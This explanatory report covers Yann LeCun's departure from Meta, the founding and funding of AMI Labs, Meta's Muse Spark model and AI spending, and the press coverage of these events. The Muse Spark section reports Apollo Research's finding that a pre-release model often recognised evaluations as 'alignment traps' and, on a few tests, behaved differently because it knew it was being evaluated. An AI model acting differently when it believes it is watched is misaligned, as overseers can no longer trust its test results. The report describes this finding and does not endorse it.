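LeCun had something to gain from the interview. He was raising money for a company whose pitch was that the rest of the industry had chosen the wrong method, and Meta was a vivid example. He also predicted that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave", and some of them were researchers a new laboratory might want to hire. But he was also taking a risk by insulting the executive in charge of AI at Meta, which was supposed to be his partner.

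Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) remarked that such outbursts are rare at the top of the world's most valuable companies. Heikkilä's article contains no reply from Meta or Wang, and Wang does not appear to have answered LeCun in public. Five months later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) came closest to a defence of Wang, drawing on interviews with his associates and with current and former Meta employees. It credits him with starting to get results but also reports criticism of his experience, so LeCun was not alone in raising it.

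Both men had reasons not to prolong the argument. Wang could not easily rebut the charge that he had never been a researcher, and he would be judged on his models anyway. A public fight with one of the field's best-known scientists would also have made recruiting harder for Meta.

### A milder tone

Later that January LeCun sounded calmer. He told MIT Technology Review that there was "no reason to be upset", though he called the loss of FAIR's robotics group a mistake.

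The loss of the robotics group is LeCun's most specific public complaint involving his own field of research. FAIR had tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms, and a laboratory without roboticists would find it harder to show that his method worked. The complaint also complicates his praise for Zuckerberg, because even if Zuckerberg liked the research, a group it needed was still lost.

LeCun had called Meta's recruits "LLM-pilled", and in Davos that month, during the World Economic Forum, he extended the insult to the whole field: "The AI industry is completely LLM-pilled." Fortune (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to focus exclusively on LLMs as one example of how dangerously uniform the industry had become. According to Fortune's earlier article, he had already said in December that he needed to leave Silicon Valley to do this kind of work. On this account, he objected less to Wang than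 to a belief that Wang's recruits shared with nearly everyone else in the industry, so moving to Google or OpenAI would not have solved the problem.

When LeCun explained his departure at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he no longer mentioned Wang. He said that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, but that through 2025 Meta had concentrated on catching up with its rivals on LLMs, in the belief that scale alone would produce human-level AI. The Next Web reports that he also said world models would first be useful for controlling factories, engines and other complex systems, whereas Meta's business was connecting people. It therefore made sense, he said, to leave and "go into high gear" on his own.

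He had less need to flatter Zuckerberg by then, because investors had already put about $1 billion into his company. But he needed customers, and telling an audience of executives that world models belonged in factories was good advertising. That reason for leaving was also more dignified than a dispute with a manager less than half his age.

### Comparing the accounts

LeCun's explanations changed more in tone than in substance. In November, in Heikkilä's January interview for the Financial Times and again in July, he said that Zuckerberg had supported his research and that much of its value lay outside Meta's business. The January interview already contains both points, although the July version can look like an attempt to smooth it over. LeCun made them as an employee, while he was leaving, and as chairman of a well-funded company. His interests were different each time, which makes the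 points more believable than if he had first raised them once he had industrial customers to win.

The business mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had never sold control systems for factories and LeCun had still worked there contentedly for years. He could answer that the industrial uses were only now becoming realistic, since V-JEPA 2 first controlled real robots in June 2025. That explains why he wanted a company, but not why he told Heikkilä that staying had become difficult.

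He attributed that to the people Meta had hired and their faith in LLMs. Of these accounts, only the Financial Times interview includes personal criticism, and in one respect it deserves more trust than the others. His statements in November and July carried little risk for him, but in the interview he criticised a company he still worked for and hoped to have as a partner, which people seldom do to make a good impression. His description of a scientist at odds with his new colleagues is probably honest, though his view of Wang's abilities is only an opinion.

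LeCun thanked Zuckerberg for supporting his research programme, though Bloomberg reported that he had trouble getting resources for it. Both accounts may be accurate. A chief executive can admire and fund a line of research while giving most of the computers, and the authority to allocate them, to somebody else. Zuckerberg did roughly that when he put FAIR under Wang, and LeCun has been much readier to criticise Wang for the result than to criticise Zuckerberg, who made the decision.

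## How did AMI Labs begin, and what did it take from Meta?

The founders of LeCun's company registered it in Paris on 15 December 2025, about two weeks before he left Meta. According to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, it was first called PengyouCo and became Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in January 2026. *Pengyou* means "friend" in Mandarin, as *ami* does in French.

### From registration to launch

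On 18 December, three days after the registration, LeCun announced on LinkedIn that Alexandre LeBrun would be chief executive. LeBrun, a French engineer, sold the language-software company Wit.ai to Facebook in 2015. He then spent four years as FAIR's head of engineering, according to an Aleph profile, before founding Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors. LeCun became executive chairman and left LeBrun to run the company. The French Tech Journal dates LeCun's arrival to February 2026, but Fortune had already reported his role in December.

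The same week, Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that the company was seeking €500 million (about $586 million) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. The terms were still under discussion, and nobody had announced an investment.

AMI Labs opened a website in January 2026 and confirmed that it would build world models. TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup* still treated the $3.5 billion valuation as a rumour. The company announced the investment on 10 March in a note it called its "official launch". It had twelve employees at that point, according to a New York Times figure cited in heise's *World model instead of LLM*.

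### What the new investors bought

The company raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million), almost 80% more than it had reportedly sought in December. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) names five lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office, Bezos Expeditions. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the Singapore state investor Temasek also took part. A start-up's first large fundraising is usually called a seed round, but LeCun joked that this one was so big that those involved called it a "coconut" round.

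Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) gives a "pre-money" valuation of $3.50 billion. That is the value the two sides agree for a company before the new cash goes in. Adding the cash gives the "post-money" valuation, and the investors' share is their cash divided by that total:

1.03 ÷ (3.50 + 1.03) = 22.7%

The new investors therefore bought about 23% of AMI Labs, assuming that all their money went into new shares. Many headlines valued the company at $3.5 billion without saying whether that included the investment. If it did, the share would have been 29%. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) supports the lower figure, because it gives the valuation as "not including dollars raised". On the December terms, again assuming a pre-money valuation, investors would have received about 14%.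 The founders gave up more of the company because they raised more money at the same price per share.

They may have given up less control. In December 2025, according to the French Tech Journal, the company divided its million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten times the votes. If a tenth of the shares were preference shares, their holders would have about 53% of the votes. Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares with ten votes each. It is unclear who holds AMI Labs' preference shares, or whether the March investors changed the arrangement.

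A billion dollars is a lot for a company with twelve employees, but not much by Meta's standards. It is about 7% of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI, and Meta spent about that much on capital expenditure every five days in 2025.

### The people

All six founders had worked at Meta, though two had left years earlier.

| Founder | Post at AMI Labs | Post at Meta | Left Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
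| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman | Chief AI scientist | End of 2025 |
| Alexandre LeBrun | Chief executive | Head of engineering, FAIR | About 2019 |
| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer | Vice-president for Europe | December 2025 |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer | Research scientist, FAIR | By 2023 |
| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer | Senior director, FAIR | By March 2026 |
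| Michael Rabbat | Vice-president of world models | Director, FAIR Montreal | By March 2026 |

Many of the other staff had also spent time at Meta. Of the 27 people on a staff list kept by The French Tech Journal, at least 14 had worked, studied or interned there. Li Jing, the head of pre-training, was a postdoctoral researcher at FAIR before he went to OpenAI. Matthew Muckley was a research engineer at FAIR. Sean Nguyen, the director of operations in New York, had supported LeCun's office at Meta.

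The group most valuable to LeCun is probably the one that built V-JEPA 2, the video model that FAIR tested on robot arms in 2025. LeCun, Rabbat and Muckley co-wrote the paper, as did David Fan and Quentin Garrido, who also work at AMI Labs. The French Tech Journal reported in October 2026 that another co-author, Mahmoud Assran, had joined the Montreal office as a founding scientist. These people know which experiments failed, information that researchers often leave out of their papers.

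AMI Labs has also recruited outside Meta. Min Lin, who runs the Singapore office, came from Sea, an internet group that owns the shopping site Shopee and has invested in AMI Labs. Other recruits came from Google DeepMind and ByteDance.

### The programme, and the rights to it

LeCun founded the company to continue the AMI programme he had run at Meta, and named it after that programme. AMI Labs has since applied for at least eleven French trademarks, according to The French Tech Journal.

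AMI Labs could use much of the science without Meta's permission. FAIR published its JEPA papers, and anyone may use a published method unless a patent covers it. Meta also released V-JEPA 2's code and trained parameters, largely under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Some of the research programme was never Meta's alone, because LeCun had developed it with colleagues at New York University as well as at FAIR.

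AMI Labs would normally need a licence to use Meta's unpublished code, data and results, or any patents Meta holds on the work. Neither AMI Labs' launch note nor Cathay's release mentions a licence, but companies often keep such agreements private, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

AMI Labs' research was also hard to separate from Meta's for much of 2026. The French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) observes that most papers by AMI Labs' staff had ties to previous employers, such as Meta, until October 2026. Research can take a year or more to reach publication, so some of the work that made AMI Labs look productive probably began before the company existed.

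### Partner, investor or client?

When LeCun left, Meta said it would be a partner of his company. Smith reported in December that Meta would not invest, and Meta was not among the investors AMI Labs named in March. In January, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta could well be AMI Labs' first client. These statements are compatible, but only the first was a commitment by Meta, and it was vague.

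By March LeCun was more guarded. In *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, an interview for the German newspaper Handelsblatt, Knees and Holtermann (2026) asked him which customers and partners he had acquired. He said it was too early to give details and that industrial partnerships would start "in the coming months". He did not present Meta as a partner, although Meta had confirmed a partnership four months earlier. Cathay's release that week introduced the six founders without mentioning that any of them had worked at Meta. It is unclear whether Meta and AMI Labs have since signed an agreement.

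Meta has a plausible reason to buy from AMI Labs. AMI Labs' mission statement lists wearable devices as well as industrial uses, and a model that could follow events in a kitchen or a street would suit Meta's AI glasses. Fung has described wearable assistants that could guide someone through the Paris metro or help them make pastry. The two companies' interests in wearables therefore overlap more than LeCun's account of his departure suggests.

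### How the plans answer his complaints

LeCun said AMI Labs chose Paris to get away from Silicon Valley, which he called "completely hypnotized" by generative AI. He and Solly also knew where to find researchers there, because LeCun had persuaded Meta to open a FAIR laboratory in the city in 2015 and Solly had helped to build it up. The other offices are also in places where the company had ties. Rabbat had run FAIR in Montreal, LeCun still teaches in New York, and two of the investors are based in Singapore. *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, published by Singapore's EDB, the government agency that attracts foreign companies, presents the city as a key base.

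Meta's extra review before publication had reportedly bothered LeCun. AMI Labs promised open publications and open-source software, and planned to earn money by licensing its technology to industrial partners. These aims can conflict, since a company that publishes its best methods has less to license. So far AMI Labs has dealt with this by publishing research and saying little about products.

According to The Next Web, LeCun extended his argument for openness in July 2026 by proposing Tapestry, a shared foundation model that countries could train together. Each participant would train a copy on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them. He argued that the West lacked a credible open platform now that Meta had stepped back from its open-weight Llama models. He presented Tapestry as separate from AMI Labs' world models.

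LeCun also wanted time. He hopes to have applications for aircraft engines, cars and robots in three to five years, according to Global Finance's *Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta*. This timeline protects researchers from the product deadlines he had complained about, as long as investors stay patient. A billion dollars in funding makes this easier, because the company doesn't have to raise money again soon.

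AMI Labs aims to apply its models in medicine through its first partner, Nabla. LeBrun told Forbes that healthcare was a big reason he took the job. A system that invents facts can hurt patients, and Nabla hopes world models will let it build products that the US Food and Drug Administration can certify. In December 2025, Nabla's board agreed to let LeBrun move to AMI Labs in return for "privileged access" to its models. He stayed as Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and Nabla later appointed Brian Manning as chief executive.

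The deal is poor evidence of customer demand, though, because LeBrun was on both sides of it and LeCun had advised Nabla. Two of the lead investors had similar ties. Cathay Innovation had backed LeBrun at Nabla from the company's early days, and LeCun advised Hiro Capital. AMI Labs had no product to judge, so these investors' confidence in the founders rested on having known them for a long time.

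### Research since the launch

V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel can both plan only a short way ahead, and the company's researchers have concentrated on this weakness. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, published in April 2026, demonstrates the problem on a real robot arm. The researchers used the V-JEPA 2 method to train a world model on about 130 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then gave it a single picture of the finished task.

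The ordinary planner never picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place, and it completed only two of seven drawer tasks. Such a planner chooses movements that bring the scene closer to the goal picture, but an arm fetching a cup may first have to move away from where it will finish. Meta's team had avoided this problem in 2025 by supplying pictures of intermediate steps. The new planner generated its own intermediate goals and could do both kinds of task from a single picture. The test covered only ten arrangements of the cup and box and the seven drawer tasks.

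H-JEPA, released on 5 October, extends the idea to several levels. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes goals down to it. With three levels, the success rate in a simulated maze rose from 18% to 73%. All five authors, including LeCun and Rabbat, gave AMI Labs as their affiliation, so this is a clearer example of the company's own work than the earlier papers. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is LeCun's doctoral student at New York University and became an intern at AMI Labs in May.

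RoboJEPA, which the French Tech Journal also treats as AMI Labs' work, appeared the same day. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as LeWorldModel's, and was trained on data from several kinds of robot. The researchers report that planning improves in a regular way as they use more computing power. LeCun objected to scaling LLMs, so this result is consistent with his position. But if world models also need scale, AMI Labs, with a billion dollars, is at a disadvantage against Google or Meta.

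*RoboJEPA* (2026) also describes tests in which real robots had to grasp, lift and move objects, again from one picture of the goal. The researchers compared their system with π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of attempts at the hardest task, picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, but failed every attempt at the simpler task of lifting one. The researchers suggest this is because the word "lift" rarely appears in the robot data used for training.

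Other papers use JEPA outside robotics. Randall Balestriero, who co-wrote H-JEPA, has applied JEPA to financial data, where there is no physical scene. These are early experiments, and other labs have had little time to repeat the October results.

### The company in late 2026

Around the time he left Meta, LeCun promised "baby" versions of his technology within a year. H-JEPA and RoboJEPA qualify if he meant research systems that plan with a learned world model, but not if he meant something a customer could use. In September 2026 Rabbat said AMI Labs was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

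Partnerships have also moved slowly. In October the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its portfolio company Analog signed memoranda of understanding with AMI Labs (TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026)). The memoranda cover physical and industrial AI, where LeCun said the first uses would be. Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together and do not oblige anyone to buy anything.

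Hiring has gone faster. LeCun told AFP, in *AI pioneer Yann LeCun spent 12 years at Meta*, that he would add 20 to 30 people "in the very short term" after the March investment. The company was still recruiting researchers and engineers in the autumn, and it has also taken on interns, some of whom already worked with its researchers. Chloe Giraut-Pierron, who joined in November 2025, before the company was registered, became vice-president of finance in October. The French Tech Journal wondered whether her appointment meant another funding round was coming, but in mid-October it still put the total raised at $1.03 billion.

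## What has Meta's superintelligence push produced since he left?

In a June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg said he wanted his new lab to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, nine months after the memo and about three months after LeCun's last day at Meta. It brought Meta back into the leading group of developers but did not put it in the lead.

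### Muse Spark

Unlike the Llama 4 models, Muse Spark is a reasoning model. It handles images as well as text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it the first product of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Meta immediately added it to the Meta AI app and website, but let only selected outside developers build on it. Some later accounts date the launch to July 2026, when Meta released version 1.1.

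Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, placed Muse Spark in its top five. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in "agentic" work, where a model uses tools to carry out a long task by itself. Meta admitted both gaps. The model's strength in health was partly deliberate, since Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data.

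In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) called the launch a bellwether for Zuckerberg's whole AI effort. Investors welcomed the model, and Meta's shares rose 6% that day.

Meta's most interesting technical claim is that its new pre-training method, which Wang's team spent nine months rebuilding, needs less than a tenth of the computing that Llama 4 Maverick needed to reach the same performance. The team estimated this by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to show how performance rises with computing. Meta made the measurement itself and compared the method with a model that had disappointed it, so the result is better evidence of Meta's progress than of a lead over its competitors.

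The team also changed how the model reasons by rewarding correct answers and penalising long thinking. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved again by lengthening its solutions. Short reasoning is cheaper to run, which matters to a company that wants to offer the model to billions of people.

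For harder questions, Meta added a "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Muse Spark scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Meta introduced the mode gradually, so most users did not have it on the first day. Maverick's two versions had caused trouble in 2025, but this time Meta stated clearly which version had earned the score.

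In the announcement, Meta reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found that a near-final version of the model recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It frequently identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, none related to dangerous abilities. The company decided that this was not a reason to withhold the model.

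### Still behind the leaders

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Zuckerberg said the focus was on strong models "at very low cost", which is a different goal from building the best one. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta did not say how the model compared with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On one coding leaderboard, it trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Those competitors have since released newer models. By 19 November, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had Neon (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). Astra matched Fable on one broad index of ability and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. Meta was already behind the older Anthropic and OpenAI models in coding, so it is very probably behind the new ones too. Its position in health and image tasks may be better.

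Meta met Zuckerberg's target in nine months if the frontier means the top handful of models on a general ranking. By the summer of 2026, however, it had not met the stricter standard of matching the best models at writing software and completing long tasks, the work they are now most valued for. That standard is closer to what Zuckerberg needed. He had hired the people who built OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models, and Meta had already stood just behind those companies at its better moments before Llama 4.

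By early August the lab had also released an image generator and a video generator, and it has an AI agent called simply Muse. Zuckerberg has claimed that more than 10 million people used Muse, according to a Fortune headline. That would be a good start for a new company, but it is a small fraction of the 3.6 billion people Meta's apps reach each day.

### From open weights to a closed flagship

Meta had released the weights of its main Llama models for free. It kept Muse Spark closed, so outsiders can use it but cannot download it, adapt it or run it on their own machines. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*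 (2026) reported.

Meta kept that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters that it marketed as able to run on a personal computer. Its Apache licence lets anyone use and modify the model commercially. Glimmer has far fewer parameters than either of the Llama 4 models Meta released.

Zuckerberg had prepared for this split in July 2025, when he told investors that releasing models too large for most outsiders to run might mainly help competitors. Glimmer fits this reasoning because ordinary developers can run it and it reveals little about the flagship. If Meta really has cut its training costs tenfold, it also has more to protect than it did with Llama 4.

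His other reason was safety, on which there is less evidence. Meta's tests don't show that releasing Muse Spark openly would have been safe. Meta concluded that the model was within safe margins on every serious risk it measured, but that conclusion applied to the model as Meta deployed it, with filters and monitoring around it. Anyone who downloads a model can remove such protections.

The dates don't support a link between the closed flagship and LeCun's departure, although he had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2. Wang's team was reportedly considering a closed model in the summer of 2025, months before LeCun left his post as chief scientist of FAIR. By then he had either lost the argument for open release or had never been part of it.

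### What it cost

In January 2026, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, after spending $72.2 billion in 2025. It attributed the growth to Meta Superintelligence Labs and its core business, without saying how much was for each. It then raised the low end of the range with each quarter's results.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Forecast for 2026 given with the results |
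|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $22.1 billion | $14.1 billion | $115–135 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion | $125–145 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $130–145 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach the low end of its latest forecast, it would have to spend another $49 billion in the last three months, 40% more than in any quarter so far.

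In the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 28%, while costs grew 55%, or about 42% without legal charges and severance pay. Research and development spending rose from $12.9 billion to $21.7 billion. Share-based pay rose 58%, although Meta had slightly fewer employees than a year before. These totals cover the whole company, but they are what one would expect after a year of hiring very expensive researchers.

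Meta has paid for this partly by borrowing. In the second quarter it raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt and bought back no shares, compared with $10.2 billion in buybacks in the same quarter of 2025. It is also planning a new class of non-voting stock, which would raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

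Meta's third-quarter profit was $9.86 billion, almost 50% below what investors expected. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, blamed legal settlements as well as AI spending. The largest settlement, with nearly all the US states, was for $18 billion, so the weak profit is a poor measure of what AI is costing Meta.

Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The business brought in about $32.8 billion in cash, slightly more than in the previous quarter, but Meta spent $34.9 billion on equipment and buildings.

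Meta's advertising growth gives some support to Zuckerberg's argument that the company can always find a use for extra computing. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more advertisements in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Meta credits part of such gains to AI that recommends posts and chooses advertisements. Much of that technology is older than the superintelligence lab, however, so the growth shows that AI makes money for Meta but not whether the Muse models do.

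In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and severance cost $1.18 billion. The savings cannot pay for the data centres. If each job had cost Meta $500,000 a year, the cuts would save $4 billion, or about 3% of the year's planned capital expenditure. They would still help Meta keep its promise to investors that operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025.

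### Who left, and what became of FAIR

LeCun predicted in January 2026 that many people still at Meta would leave. He was right about his own field. By October, AMI Labs employed two former senior managers of FAIR and several of the researchers who built V-JEPA 2. But he helped make the prediction come true, because he was recruiting for AMI Labs when he made it.

There is less evidence of a wider exodus. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 and 75,472 in June 2026, though the June figure still included most of the 8,000 whose jobs it had cut. The fall is weak evidence about AI researchers, because they are a small part of the company and employees who are laid off have not quit over its research policy. Meta was also hiring, and in January it told investors to expect higher pay costs from new recruits in 2026, particularly in AI. Wang, whose inexperience LeCun had thought would repel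 researchers, was still running the division in November.

FAIR is still one of the division's four groups, but it is much weaker than it was. Within about a year it lost its chief scientist, several senior managers and its robotics group, on top of the staff Wang cut in October 2025.

World models seem to have no place in Meta's main plan. The Muse Spark announcement describes three routes to "personal superintelligence": better pre-training, more reinforcement learning, and more reasoning before each answer. All three are ways to improve an LLM. The announcement does not mention FAIR. Meta still has V-JEPA 2 and could return to world models, perhaps for its glasses, but it would do so without many of the people who know the method best.

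### The argument of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Meta's competitor Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence lab, reacted by writing on X that "superintelligence is arriving".

Lichtenberg (2026) quotes much of the post in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. Wang thought that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limit. He also called it lazy for the industry to treat superintelligence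 as inevitable, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, responded that elected officials should stop the leading labs from handing control to machines. Wang replied that the path was not inevitable. He cited Meta's months-long delay in launching a Muse model as evidence of restraint.

According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Wang wrote that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to use "the vast majority of compute" to serve people and customers rather than for self-improvement. Some accounts have since credited Meta with supporting an immediate ban on self-improving AI, which goes beyond Wang's quoted posts. Zuckerberg's request would limit only the share of compute used for self-improvement, so a lab with Meta's budget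 could still spend billions of dollars on it. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2025 that self-improvement was a very important area of research.

The proposal also suits Meta. A company with billions of users will want most of its computers to serve them anyway, and a lab that is behind could gain if the leaders slow down. This doesn't make Wang insincere, and his tone was much darker than his employer's. In an essay that August, Zuckerberg had called it "surprising" that AI developers' discussions were so "filled with doom". The two men agree that people should keep power over AI, but Wang sounds far less confident that they will.

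The same weekend, LeCun returned to his familiar examples of cars and robots, remarking sarcastically that we apparently have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself anywhere. In French coverage, Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, contrasted this with the warning from Wang, his former colleague, and Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* presented LeCun as responding to both Wang and Elon Musk. But the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), which follows the conversation more closely, describes the comment as a reply to Musk, who had declared that superintelligence was already here.

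LeCun has a strong case against Musk. Zuckerberg's 2025 definition of superintelligence requires it to surpass people in every way, and a system that cannot drive as widely as a teenager can does not meet that definition. Wang's claim was about where AI is going, and he based it on AI research, which happens mostly on computers, so the lack of a driverless car does little to refute it. If models learn to carry out AI research by themselves, they might find the method for driving and housework that LeCun is looking for.

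## How did observers read the timing, and which readings fit the evidence?

The Financial Times reported LeCun's plan to leave on 11 November 2025, twenty days after Meta cut about 600 AI jobs and a little over four months after Zuckerberg put FAIR under Wang. Most observers assumed the reorganisation had driven him out, but disagreed about which part. Some pointed to Wang, some to Meta's bet on LLMs, and some to the decline of long-term research. Others thought LeCun had produced too little for Meta, that investors had given him a better option, or that both sides were glad to part.

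### Many articles, few sources

Most of the articles are based on three reports, so their number adds little to the evidence. In November, eWeek's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* (2025) and Datamation's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Shocks Meta With Exit Plan* (2025) relied on the Financial Times for LeCun's plans. A week later, Bloomberg reported that he had clashed with colleagues, and other outlets repeated it. The January commentary drew mainly on Heikkilä's interview with him.

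SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) was unusually cautious about why LeCun left. It noted that he had not said whether the turmoil at Meta was a factor, and said only that his exit was "perhaps related" to his doubts about LLMs.

Two reports based on their own sources are better evidence: The Information's story about FAIR's publication rules and a Wall Street Journal profile of 14 November, part of which appears in Climateer Invest's *He’s Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025). The Journal drew on people who had worked with LeCun and described him as "increasingly sidelined" and largely a figurehead.

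LeCun had stopped managing FAIR by 2018, and he told MIT Technology Review that in a way he had hated being a director. Several articles made his later demotion look bigger than it was. eWeek said he had led FAIR since 2013, and Bloomberg described him as running a research lab.

### The order of events

Meta's decisions shortly before LeCun resigned may not have caused his departure, so it helps to compare them with what he was saying and doing at the time.

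| Date | Meta | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Moves FAIR into Reality Labs; many researchers leave | Publishes his plan for world models |
| 2023 | Releases Llama and Llama 2 | Predicts that developers will soon abandon LLMs |
| March–April 2024 | Loses at least three more senior AI staff | Calls LLMs "doomed" in a Harvard talk |
| April–June 2025 | Llama 4 disappoints; Pineau leaves; Zuckerberg puts FAIR under Wang | Advises researchers not to work on LLMs |
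| July 2025 | Names Zhao chief scientist of the new lab | Writes that his role is unchanged |
| August 2025 | Wang asks FAIR to supply TBD Lab with ideas | Stays on as FAIR's chief scientist |
| September 2025 | Reportedly requires an extra review of FAIR's papers | Reportedly talks of giving up that post |
| October 2025 | Cuts about 600 AI jobs | Tells an audience that he has not been making friends at Meta |
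| November 2025 | Confirms a partnership with his company | Is in early talks with investors by the 11th; confirms his exit on the 19th |
| December 2025 | | Founders register the company; he leaves Meta |

LeCun's criticism of LLMs and FAIR's loss of researchers both began long before Wang joined Meta. By the time *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues* (Goldman, 2024) counted that spring's three senior departures, more than half of the first Llama paper's authors had already left. LeCun's doubts and the loss of researchers therefore can't by themselves explain why he left in 2025 rather than in 2023 or 2024.

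### An old disagreement about LLMs

In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025) gave the best-known version of the argument that Meta had committed itself to a technology LeCun rejected. She wrote that a scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough "probably won't last long" at a company "desperate to catch up with the herd". She thought the outcome had been clear since June 2025, when Zuckerberg invested in Scale and hired Wang.

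Meta's commitment to LLMs alone does not explain when LeCun left. Heikkilä writes that Meta's leaders decided to "put all their chips" into Llama after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. LeCun stayed for three more years, and in the first he argued for releasing Llama 2 to the public.

LeCun was also open about his opinion in those years. Fortune (2023) reported his prediction that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years. The day before that article appeared, Zuckerberg had announced the release of I-JEPA, an image model and the first step in LeCun's alternative programme. Zuckerberg was therefore promoting LeCun's research while Meta was building LLMs.

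Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with LeCun for years, disputes how long LeCun has criticized language models. According to Marcus, LeCun was still praising Meta's own models in November 2022 and turned against the technology only after Galactica, Meta's language model for science, failed and ChatGPT overshadowed the company's work. This probably dates the change too late, because LeCun had published his plan for world models that June and an essay on the limits of language models in August. But even if Marcus is right, LeCun had been a public critic for two and a half years before Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs.

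Observers also disagreed about how isolated LeCun was. He called the whole industry "LLM-pilled", but Semafor described his view that scaling LLMs would not produce superintelligence as "more or less consensus", and Marcus cited a survey in which most AI researchers shared it. These claims are compatible if many researchers doubted that LLMs were enough but their employers still put their money into LLMs. LeCun had tolerated disagreement from colleagues since 2022, but he had more to lose from a change in what Meta funded.

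LeCun's tone after leaving Meta is a poor guide to what he had felt before. In the spring of 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told a podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling LLMs. In an article quoted by New Savanna (2026), Cade Metz of The New York Times found him "increasingly vocal" against the "herd" in Silicon Valley once he had left. This could suggest that Meta had been holding him back, but the podcast remark weakens that reading, and by the following January he also had a company to promote.

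### The new manager

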